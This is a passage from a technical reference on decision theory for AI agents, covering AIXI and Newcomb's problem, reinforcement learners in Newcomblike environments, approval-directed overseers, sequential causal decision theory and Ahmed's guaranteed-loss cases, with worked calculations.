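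Another suggestion was a program that fixes the contents in advance and then runs forever without printing anything if the action doesn't match. AIXI's formula allows such programs, and they add nothing to the value of an action after which they print nothing. Suppose there are two with equal weight w. One has a full box and prints nothing if AIXI takes both boxes, and the other has an empty box and prints nothing if AIXI takes one. Taking one box is then worth w × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth w × 1,000, the same ratio as for an evidential decision theorist facing a perfect predictor. Opponents answered that the same programs are shorter without the condition that stops them from printing, and fit AIXI's past equally well.

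For a single game, the opponents have the stronger case. One supporter of one-boxing estimated that the extra clause adds a penalty of under a hundred bits and said that a few hundred bits of evidence are easy to get. But without relevant evidence, AIXI takes one box only if the penalty is below about nine bits, and it can't get that evidence by taking both boxes. The prospect of many rounds doesn't help much either. With a penalty of a hundred bits, more than 10^27 rounds would have to remain before a test was worth $1,000.

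The supporters' case is stronger if AIXI sometimes takes one box for another reason. In their example, AIXI lives in a house and plays the game many times. Sometimes it wants the money, and sometimes it doesn't want the money in the house because of burglars. If its choices look random, a program that doesn't read them has to list the boxes' contents round by round, which adds about one bit per round to its length. After about ninety rounds, the action-reading program reaches the threshold even if it started with a hundred-bit penalty. Critics objected that this isn't Newcomb's problem, in which the agent always prefers a million dollars to a thousand. They are right about the rounds in which AIXI doesn't want the money, but those rounds still give it evidence it can use in the rounds in which it does.

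A better objection to the example is that a program that models the predictor may be able to predict AIXI's choices. If AIXI takes one box whenever there has been a burglary nearby, a program could compute the predictor's forecast from the news that AIXI has already received. It would then get every round right without reading the action or listing the contents, and AIXI would take both boxes if it believed that program. Only a choice that differs from the program's forecast, but that the real predictor foresees, can refute the program. So the evidence for the action-reading program comes from choices that are hard to compute from AIXI's history.

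If AIXI does come to take one box, it does so because it believes that its choice affects the contents, which is false in Newcomb's problem. The mistake happens to earn it a million dollars. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* similarly says that both CDT and EDT fail to capture the problem's causal structure accurately.

### Agents that learn from reward

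The claim that any toy learning agent would take one box can be checked more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen gave basic reinforcement learning agents a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot chooses whether to make a repair. Such agents learn from the rewards that follow their actions. They learned the action with the highest expected utility, which the paper attributes to their maximising expected reward.

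*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) later supported the opposite conclusion. It studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, if other drivers know that a type of self-driving car rarely takes risks, they cut it off more often, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively. The agents in the paper are value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

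In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x that the agent will take one box, but not which action the agent will actually take. The opaque box contains 10 with probability x and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5. The average payoffs are

One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

The policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at any given x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that compares actions will take both more often. This lowers x, and with it the value of each action. If the learner keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on is to take both boxes every time, which earns 5.

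Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action that looks best, any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. Of the two choices, only taking both boxes meets this condition.

Without enough exploration, the learner only has to meet the weaker condition that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so a learner that stops two-boxing early on can keep one-boxing.

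Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which an agent that nearly always goes to its current favourite can't do.

The forum's claim about toy agents therefore depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee. The reward then depends only on the action, as in an ordinary learning problem, and a learner that tries both actions will find that taking one box pays more. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a system's source code may be able to work out its probabilities but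 not the outcome of each random choice.

AIXI resembles the agents in the ordinary version, even if its predictor knows only its policy. The learners in the paper explore at random, so one that takes both boxes while exploring may still find the million there. AIXI instead always picks an action with the highest value under its formula, so any test it runs is part of its policy, and a predictor who knows the policy can foresee the test. When AIXI takes one box to see what happens, such a predictor will have put the million in it.

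### Agents with an overseer

So far the reward has been the money itself. It may instead be a score that an overseer, such as a person or a program, gives to an AI system's actions. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows that the agent then uses one decision theory to choose the action it expects to score highest, and the overseer uses another to estimate how much good the action did.

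Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got, the score reflects that amount, whatever the overseer's theory. The agent still has to decide whether its choice is evidence about the money, so its own theory governs its behaviour, as in the original problem.

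Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, not the money. An overseer who uses EDT scores taking one box at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. An overseer who uses CDT scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one. The agent's action causes the score in either case, so CDT and EDT agents both take one box if the overseer uses EDT and both boxes if the overseer uses CDT.

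Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer should have the overseer give the score before learning anything more about the outcome. The scores will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, the designers have to make the two theories agree. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn over many rounds.

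For AIXI, though, the second arrangement removes the obstacle that the forum users argued over. When the overseer uses EDT and sees only the action, a program that reads AIXI's choice and prints a higher score for taking one box correctly describes what happens, without any exception to ordinary physics. AIXI can learn this program by trying each action and seeing the score.

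## Sequential causal decision theory

AIXI doesn't need an account of where its actions come from, because it isn't part of the world it models. A physicalistic agent is part of that world, so it needs such an account, since the same facts may influence both its choices and its percepts. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the agent a joint model of its actions and percepts, then ask what causal decision theory recommends when the agent must make a sequence of choices instead of one.

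### A model with the agent in it

Their model, μ, extends the three-node graph for Newcomb's problem through time. It starts with a single hidden state s, followed by an action, a percept, another action, another percept, and so on. Arrows run from the hidden state to every action and percept, and from each action and percept to everything that comes later. For two steps, the probability of the whole situation is

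μ(s, a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂) = μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

In the toxoplasmosis problem, for example, μ(a₁ | s) is the chance that an infected or a healthy person pets the kitten.

By the rules of probability, any distribution over these five variables can be written in this form. Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to be causal, so that each one describes how the earlier variables bring about the next. The do-operator depends on this requirement because deleting one factor makes sense only if the others would stay the same when someone set the action from outside.

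The agent knows its model μ and, unlike AIXI, doesn't have to learn it. It doesn't know the hidden state or its own future actions. Everitt and colleagues assume that μ is accurate in every way that matters to the agent, so any bad decision comes from the planning, not the model.

The action probabilities in μ are separate from the agent's policy, which is deterministic. In the code that accompanies the paper, Leike and Everitt describe these probabilities as partial information about the agent, or as the beliefs that other agents hold about it. The agent may take an action to which μ assigns a low probability.

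### Plans that the agent will keep

An agent with several choices ahead has to evaluate whole policies, because the value of its first action depends on what it does next. It can choose badly if it expects to follow a plan that it will later abandon.

Suppose a machine offers a prize of $1 at the first step, $2 at the second, and so on until the agent collects it. The agent takes into account only the current percept and the next one. Waiting one step always adds $1 to the prize, so at every step the agent plans to collect it at the next step, and it never collects anything. Its policy is not time-consistent, because the agent repeatedly drops its plan to collect the prize when the time comes.

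The trouble comes from a planning window that moves forward with the agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) studies this problem for discount functions, which specify how much less the agent values later utility. Robert Strotz had shown that geometric discount functions, which shrink the value of utility by the same proportion at every step, are the only ones that can move forward with the agent without making its plans change.

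Everitt and colleagues use a simpler remedy. Their agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and cares only about the total utility up to step m. With a lifetime of ten steps, the agent in the example waits until the tenth step and collects $10.

The agent calculates values backwards from the end of its life. It first works out what it would do at the last step after every possible history, then uses those answers to choose at the step before, and so on. A policy is optimal and time-consistent if, after every history, including those the agent doesn't expect to reach, it picks the action with the highest value at that point.

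### The causal value of a policy

Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) fills in the values. For a policy π, the value of taking action a after history h is

V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(hae, a′)], with a′ = π(hae)

The first factor is the probability of percept e if an outside intervention set the next action to a. Inside the brackets, u(e) is the utility that the agent receives immediately. The other term is the value of the remaining steps, after a and e are added to the history and the policy picks the following action a′. This term is zero when no steps remain, so at the last step SCDT is the same as ordinary CDT. The calculation has the same structure as AIXI's, with μ(e | h, do(a)) in place of the mixture's prediction ξ(e | h, a).

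To find that probability, delete the factor for the action a, add up over the hidden states, and divide by the probability of the history. The result is

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The action a appears in the prediction for each hidden state but not in the weights μ(s | h). An evidential agent would use μ(s | h, a) instead. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who considered unconditional weights essential to CDT.

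Once the agent has acted, though, its action a is part of the history and counts as evidence about the hidden state. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that because of this change, there are series of choices in which an agent following causal decision theory is certain to lose.

### Why no action can have probability zero

Unlike CDT's formula for a single choice, SCDT uses the probability of the agent's own action when it plans more than one step ahead. To evaluate the second step, the agent needs μ(s | h) for a history that contains its first action. If the model gives that action probability zero, the calculation divides by zero and the value is undefined. Evidential agents have this problem even at the first step.

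Everitt and colleagues therefore require every action to have a probability above zero after every possible history, whatever the hidden state. The agent's action is then uncertain in the model, even though the agent's deterministic policy has already settled it. They accept this mismatch between the model and reality. Leike and Everitt add that an agent that knew its next action could decide to take a different one, which would be a paradox.

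In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) are less willing to accept the mismatch. They consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A sufficiently accurate model of that world gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take, so an evidential agent can't compare its options. Adding some uncertainty by hand makes the formula work, but they say this "seems unsatisfactory".

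Real randomness doesn't solve the problem either. In their example, an agent almost always takes a poor action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, it has probably been damaged, so it would pay a lot to have itself reset. An evidential agent may therefore reject the best action because of what would normally cause it, even though choosing it deliberately wouldn't involve any damage.

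Soares and Fallenstein direct this example at EDT. An SCDT agent avoids the mistake when evaluating the action, but when it plans the next step, the action is already in the history. The agent then infers that cosmic rays have probably hit it, and it may plan to pay for the reset. The requirement of Everitt and colleagues ensures that the calculation has an answer, but that answer can still be bad if the small probabilities represent strange accidents. They are less troublesome in Newcomb's problem because there they represent the predictor's ordinary errors.

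### Intervening on the whole policy

EDT has two natural sequential versions. In SAEDT, the agent treats only its next action as evidence, while in SPEDT it treats its whole future policy as evidence. CDT might seem to split in the same way, because an agent could intervene on its next action alone or on every action for the rest of its life. Everitt and colleagues prove that the choice makes no difference to what the agent expects to perceive next:

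μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(a)), where a = π(h)

Two steps are enough to show why. Suppose the agent's life is just beginning, and someone sets both of its actions according to π. This deletes both action factors from the model and leaves

μ(s, e₁, e₂ | do(π)) = μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

where a₂ is the action that π picks after a₁ and e₁. To get the probability of the first percept alone, add up over all second percepts. For any given hidden state, first percept and pair of actions, the probabilities of the possible second percepts add up to 1. The last factor therefore disappears, whatever a₂ is. Adding up over hidden states then gives

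μ(e₁ | do(π)) = Σ_s μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) = μ(e₁ | do(a₁))

For a longer life, the same step removes the last percept, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. If the agent already has a history h, μ(s | h) replaces μ(s).

Under ordinary conditioning, the proof fails because the factor μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) stays in the product. If a planned action is more likely under one hidden state than another, conditioning on it changes the agent's belief about the hidden state, and so about the first percept. Evidential decision theory therefore has two sequential versions.

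The proof also requires μ to be a proper probability distribution. Some of AIXI's programs stop printing after certain actions. In a model that includes them, the last factor can sum to less than 1, and a planned action could then affect the probability of an earlier percept.

According to *Subjective Causality* (2024), when agents use causal models to compare sequences of simple interventions, their preferences don't depend on the order or timing of the interventions, so those preferences are consistent over time.

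Everitt and colleagues conclude that CDT has only one natural sequential extension. Their proof supports this if intervening on a policy means setting each of its actions in turn.

### A contract before the prediction

In the main example for SCDT, the agent can sign a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. Signing costs $300,000, and the contract requires the agent to pay another $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The predictor again has a 1% error rate, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

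| Policy | Value for SCDT | Value for SAEDT and SPEDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, then take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The SCDT agent works backwards from its second choice. If it has signed, taking both boxes would gain it the $1,000 in the transparent box but incur the $2,000 penalty, so it would take one. If it has refused, it would take both, as in the original problem. At the first step it compares $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 for signing with $501,000 for refusing, so it signs. The evidential agents expect $990,000 from refusing and taking one box, so they don't sign.

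Signing is worth so much because it causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing. In the formal version, this is certain, because Leike and Everitt's code puts the million in the box after the agent signs, whatever the hidden state was and whatever the agent does next. An agent that signed and then took both boxes would still get the million. Compared with taking one box, it would lose only the difference between the penalty and the extra $1,000.

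If the agent could sign only after the forecast, signing and taking one box would be worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $200,000, and the SCDT agent would refuse. Neal uses the same distinction between acting before and after the forecast to specify the original problem. He gives the participant plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier deliberation might influence the forecast.

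An SCDT agent that gives the box an even chance of being full would pay up to $499,000 for the contract. An agent that knows it will take both boxes after refusing the contract, and that the predictor is 99% accurate, could put the chance of a full box at 1% if it refuses. Refusing would then be worth only $11,000, so the agent would pay up to $989,000. The model's even prior leaves out this information about the agent's policy, but the agent signs the $300,000 contract with either prior.

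The contract also shows that time consistency guarantees little. The SCDT agent correctly foresees what it would do after refusing, and pays $300,000 to avoid that position. Soares and Fallenstein regard this kind of payment as a sign that something is wrong with CDT. They describe an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it should not, because the two agents no longer affect each other, even though the game and the agent's preferences are the same as before.

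A defender of CDT can reply that the agent's causal powers have changed even though its preferences haven't. That is a fair description of the contract too. But the contract leaves the agent exposed to anyone who obtained its source code earlier and can use it to predict the agent, because no contract the agent signs now can affect what that person has already learned.

### Moving the money out of the hidden state

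SCDT's verdict also depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance events in the environment. In the original Newcomb's problem with the 1% error rate, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. The model gives these probabilities to what the agent does and what it receives:

| Action and payout | Probability |
|---|---|
| One box, $1,000,000 | 0.495 |
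| One box, $0 | 0.005 |
| Both boxes, $1,000 | 0.495 |
| Both boxes, $1,001,000 | 0.005 |

A second model has only one possible hidden state, so the hidden state contains no information. The agent takes each action with probability 0.5. If it takes one box, the environment pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. If it takes both, the environment pays $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 otherwise. Every probability in the table stays the same.

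| | SCDT's value for one box | SCDT's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the box in the hidden state | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Content of the box left to chance | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the second model, an SCDT agent takes one box. The weights μ(s | h) and μ(s | h, a) are both 1 for the only hidden state, so SCDT and SAEDT give the same values. Everitt and colleagues show how to turn every model into one with a single hidden state without changing the probability of any history, so the two theories can be made to agree in any problem. If offered the contract in the second model, the SCDT agent would refuse it and take one box.

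The change doesn't affect SAEDT or SPEDT, because their values depend only on the probabilities of actions and percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which describes a learning agent that is part of its environment, builds on SAEDT.

A natural objection is that the second model is false. Its arrow from action to percept makes the payout depend on the action, as if chance filled the box after the agent chose, but in the story the predictor filled it beforehand. The second model therefore breaks the requirement that every factor be causal, even though it gets all the probabilities right. It makes the same mistake as the AIXI program that reads the action before computing the content of the box.

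The objection is correct, but it relies on knowing the story. An agent that had only records of actions and payouts couldn't tell the models apart, because both models give every record the same probability. If it gave the second model weight p and the first model weight 1 − p, it would take one box if p exceeded about 0.00102, the same threshold as for AIXI with this predictor. Ordinary play would not change p.

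Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, provides a partial rule. He describes each variable by an equation that contains its causes and an error term for everything else. The error terms must be independent of one another, so anything that influences two of the variables needs its own variable. Under this rule, the model must explicitly include whatever links the agent's choice to the content of the box. But the modeller still has to know which common causes exist.

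The action can also be hard to place in the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors but no single node for "the agent's action". A model that treats the action as one node may omit effects that matter, such as damage from overheating when a choice takes too much computation.

Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must decide what goes into the hidden state, and that finding a general principle for this remains an open problem.

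### A node for the decision rule

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues make some of these decisions explicit. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because how the predictor forecasts depends on the kind of agent it faces. This arrow replaces the separate node for the agent's predisposition.

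With this graph, CDT and EDT each give the same advice as before. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the decision rule, while conditioning leaves it in place. An evidential agent can therefore reason back from its decision to its rule, and from there to the prediction and the money.

These graphs require a modeller to show where the link between the choice and the prediction comes from, instead of putting it into a general hidden state or leaving it to chance. For MacDermott and colleagues, such a graph is correct if it predicts the results of measuring and intervening on its variables, and the modeller has to specify how to do both for each variable. In a randomised trial that the predictor couldn't foresee, the first Newcomb model above predicts average payouts of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, provided half the boxes are full. The second predicts $990,000 and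 $11,000. The trial could therefore distinguish between the two models, which ordinary observation can't do.

For some problems, though, it isn't clear what the intervention should be. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code, and each agent's policy is the result of compiling that code. Intervening on the agent's policy could mean changing the result only on its own machine, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which would also change the twin's policy. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of causality physical and the second logical. They add that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn a logical model from observation and experiment.

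The claim that CDT has only one sequential extension is also limited to graphs without a decision rule node. MacDermott and colleagues describe an "updateless" version of CDT that intervenes on the decision rule instead of the decision. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is an effect of the rule, so with the 99% predictor, a one-boxing rule has an expected value of $990,000 and a two-boxing rule $11,000. This theory therefore recommends taking one box even without a contract. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover it, because their graph has no node for the policy, and their policy intervention sets the actions one by one after the predictor has made its prediction.

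A strict causal decision theorist may refuse to count this as CDT, because the predictor has already examined the agent's rule by the time the agent faces the boxes, and changing the rule then would be too late to affect the prediction. But this objection depends on a view about what the agent can still change, which the proof doesn't establish.

MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with a single decision. Extending their comparison to a sequence of choices would require a separate rule for each choice. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) has graphs that include such rules, and an agent may choose each rule in response to any other mechanism in the graph.

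## Whether an agent's own past actions count as evidence

SCDT and AIXI both treat the next action as an intervention. An SCDT agent also uses its earlier actions as evidence about the hidden state, but AIXI doesn't, because its weights depend only on how well each program predicted the percepts.

### A kitten yesterday and a test today

Suppose an agent petted a kitten yesterday. As before, half the population has the parasite, and infected people pet kittens with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. The agent enjoyed petting the kitten but observed nothing about its own health. Today a clinic offers to test the agent, and to cure it if it is infected, for 6 units of utility. An infected agent that declines will lose 10 units.

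The SCDT agent counts yesterday's petting as evidence, so it assigns probability 0.8 to being infected. Its expected loss from declining is 8, so it takes the test. An AIXI-style agent starts with two hypotheses, infected and healthy, with equal weight. Both predicted yesterday's percept equally well, so the weights are still equal. This agent's expected loss from declining is 5, so it declines.

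After any history, the two agents weight a hidden state s in proportion to

SCDT: μ(s) × (probability of the past actions, given s) × (probability of the past percepts, given s and the actions)

AIXI-style: μ(s) × (probability of the past percepts, given s and the actions)

If the AIXI-style agent had perceived its own urge to pet the kitten, that percept could have changed the weights it gives to different programs. The petting itself could matter only if the agent also considered programs in which petting helps cause the infection.

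Everitt and colleagues write that all their agents treat past actions as evidence, but later say that a causal agent doesn't consider its actions evidence "at all". Their definition of SCDT agrees with the first statement, and this has an odd consequence for planning.

### When the money arrives a step later

An SCDT agent planning several steps ahead treats its first action as an intervention when predicting the first percept and as evidence when predicting every later percept.

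Take Newcomb's problem with a 1% error rate and an even chance that the box is full, but delay the payout by one step. The agent chooses its boxes and receives a blank percept. It then presses one of two buttons, which do nothing, and gets the money. (The figures for this problem, and those for SCDT and for intervening throughout in the rest of the discussion, are this reference's own calculations from the published definition.)

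The blank percept is certain and has no utility, so the value of the first action is the money the agent expects at the second step. By then the history includes the choice of boxes, and the probability of a full box is 0.99 after taking one box and 0.01 after taking both. An agent that intervenes on both planned actions leaves this probability at 0.5.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| SCDT, immediate payout | $500,000 | $501,000 |
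| SCDT, payout one step later | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervening on both actions, payout one step later | $500,000 | $501,000 |

So an SCDT agent takes both boxes if the money comes immediately and one box if it comes a step later, even though the delay doesn't change what the agent can cause. A modeller could reverse the agent's choice by dividing the same stretch of time into two steps instead of one.

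The delay doesn't always help the agent, either. If an infected agent falls ill one step after meeting the kitten, petting has a value of −7 under SCDT and not petting has a value of −2, the same as under EDT, so the agent leaves the kitten alone.

The paper's sequential examples don't show this effect because the first action in each is equally likely under every hidden state, so it isn't evidence about that state. In the precommitment example, the agent signs the contract with probability 0.5 whether the box is full or empty.

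### Two ways to intervene on a plan

The proof that intervening on a whole policy is the same as intervening on the next action might seem to rule this out. But it covers only the next percept after a given history. When the agent predicts the second percept, its first action is already in that history, and both sides of the equation condition on it. The proof doesn't compare

μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, do(a₂)) with μ(e₂ | e₁, do(a₁), do(a₂))

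In the delayed problem, the left-hand side gives a full box a probability of 0.99 after the agent takes one box, while the right-hand side gives it 0.5.

CDT therefore has at least two sequential versions. SCDT conditions on past actions, while the other version treats every action, past, present or planned, as an intervention. An agent using the second version evaluates plans as AIXI does, with the hidden states as its hypotheses.

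Both versions are time-consistent if the agent keeps treating its past actions as its plan assumed. An SCDT agent expects to condition on its first action once it has taken it, so it evaluates later steps with the beliefs it will have then. An agent that treats all its actions as interventions never updates on them, so it has no reason to abandon its plan.

An agent may not follow its own plan if it intervenes on every action when planning but conditions on its actions once it has taken them. Suppose such an agent meets the kitten today and knows that the clinic will offer the test tomorrow. Its best plan is to pet the kitten and decline the test, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 1 − 6 = −5 for petting and taking the test. Tomorrow, having petted the kitten, it will assign probability 0.8 to being infected. Declining will then be worth −8 and the test −6, so it will take the test.

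### A guaranteed loss

Ahmed's argument that a causal agent can be certain to lose relies on the agent's beliefs changing in this way after it has chosen. Ahmed blames the loss on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the actions they are considering, which lets them ignore connections that any observer could see.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives a version of one of Ahmed's cases in which the loss is certain. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and a $50 debt if it forecast that the agent would take both. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

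| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet that the forecast was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that the forecast was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that the forecast was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely. At the second stage, it will bet that the forecast was right, whichever boxes it took. Knowing this, it compares the first and third rows. It doesn't treat its first choice as evidence, so it values taking one box at 0.5 × $75 + 0.5 × (−$125) = −$25 and taking both at −$15. It takes both boxes and is certain to lose $15, although the choices in the second row would have guaranteed it $25.

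The loss depends on the agent's initial belief. If the agent starts out more than 55% confident that the opaque box holds $50, it takes one box instead.

Ahmed's agent ignores the evidence from its first choice when making that choice, but then uses it when placing the bet. Neither of the two sequential versions of CDT does both, and neither accepts the guaranteed loss.

| | Choices | Value at the start | Average payoff against the 90% predictor |
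|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's causal agent | Both boxes, bet that the forecast was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| SCDT | One box, bet that the forecast was right | $55 | $55 |
| Intervening throughout | Both boxes, bet that the forecast was wrong | $35 | −$45 |

The SCDT agent does best because all the money arrives after the second choice, so it evaluates the first choice almost as an evidential agent would. The agent that treats every choice as an intervention avoids a guaranteed loss but loses more on average, because it bets against a predictor that is usually right.

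### Whether the loss shows a mistake

Some defenders of CDT accept the loss and deny that it is irrational. Causal decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because taking one is sure to leave them worse off than an available alternative. Ahmed argues that they should apply the same principle to sequences of choices. In a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) replies that an agent directly controls only its present choice. On this view, a sequence is rational if each choice in it is.

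The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar reply in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He compares the agent's future choices to those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Spencer, who thinks CDT is false for other reasons, agrees that the guaranteed loss isn't irrational. He models the case above as a prisoner's dilemma between the agent at the first stage and the agent at the second.

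This reply explains why the agent can't simply carry out the best sequence, but not why it should make its first choice using beliefs that it knows the choice will change.

Schwarz offers another answer to a second case of Ahmed's, in which the agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if a predictor forecast that the agent would press, and pays $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Pressing and then betting therefore loses $0.50 either way. Ahmed argues that a causal agent will press and then bet if it thinks the predictor is more likely than not to have forecast pressing.

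Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that this belief shouldn't stay fixed while the agent deliberates. An agent that trusts the predictor and becomes convinced that it won't press should also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this. Deliberation can then settle in three places:

- The agent decides to press and expects to lose $0.50.
- It decides not to press and expects to win $0.50.
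- It remains undecided and expects to break even.

Schwarz favours a version of CDT that requires the best stable decision, so the agent doesn't press and wins the bet. A version that allows any stable decision may still let the agent lose.

Schwarz's version has its own drawback. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he describes a problem with two buttons in which the only stable plan is to press both, which pays $10. Once the agent has pressed the first, not pressing the second is also stable and pays $12, so his version requires the agent to abandon its plan. He proves that the permissive version never makes a plan unacceptable in this way, provided the agent receives no outside information between its choices.

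His answer also requires the agent's beliefs about the forecast to change as it deliberates. Neither an SCDT agent nor AIXI can avoid a loss this way, because an SCDT agent's beliefs about the hidden state stay the same while it compares its next actions, and AIXI has no beliefs about which action it will take.

SCDT avoids the guaranteed loss in Spencer's case, but not in one from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz discusses in *More troublesome sequential choices*. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has forecast both choices and put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the one after that.

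Suppose the agent takes A, and let x be the probability that the predictor expects it to keep A rather than exchange it for B. Keeping A is worth 100x − 100, and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is better by $40 whatever x is, so the SCDT agent pays to exchange. If the predictor foresaw this, B is empty and the agent has lost $60.

An agent that treats all its actions, including past ones, as interventions learns nothing from having taken A. If it considers the three final forecasts equally likely, each box is worth nothing on average, so it keeps A and breaks even. It therefore does better than SCDT here, whereas it did worse in Spencer's case.

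Schwarz agrees that it seems odd to pay for an exchange whichever box one took. He replies that the predictor treats causal agents worse from the start, because it puts a debt in an agent's first box if the agent will pay to exchange that box, and nothing otherwise.

The problem may extend beyond CDT. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions about belief behind these charges of inconsistency lead to similar trouble for every decision theory that meets two attractive conditions.

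### Sequence models that read their own outputs

Engineers face the same question when they take a model trained to predict someone's behaviour and use it to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. Everitt and Hutter co-wrote both this paper and SCDT.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include where the prize was beforehand. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

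Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability one to having picked the prize, whichever box it opens, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

They correct this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so the model learns from an action's results but not from having chosen it. This is the AIXI-style rule from the kitten example. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally avoids the error because its models, like AIXI's, don't assign probabilities to actions.

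A longer example has five slot machines. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitating model plays machine 3 once and wins nothing. If it counts its choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best changes from 0.2 to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

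The model's probability for machine 3 rises after a loss on it. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the agent conditioned on its own actions, it mostly repeated a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several machines in all three runs and mostly played the best one by the end. Three runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but the calculation shows why it can persist.

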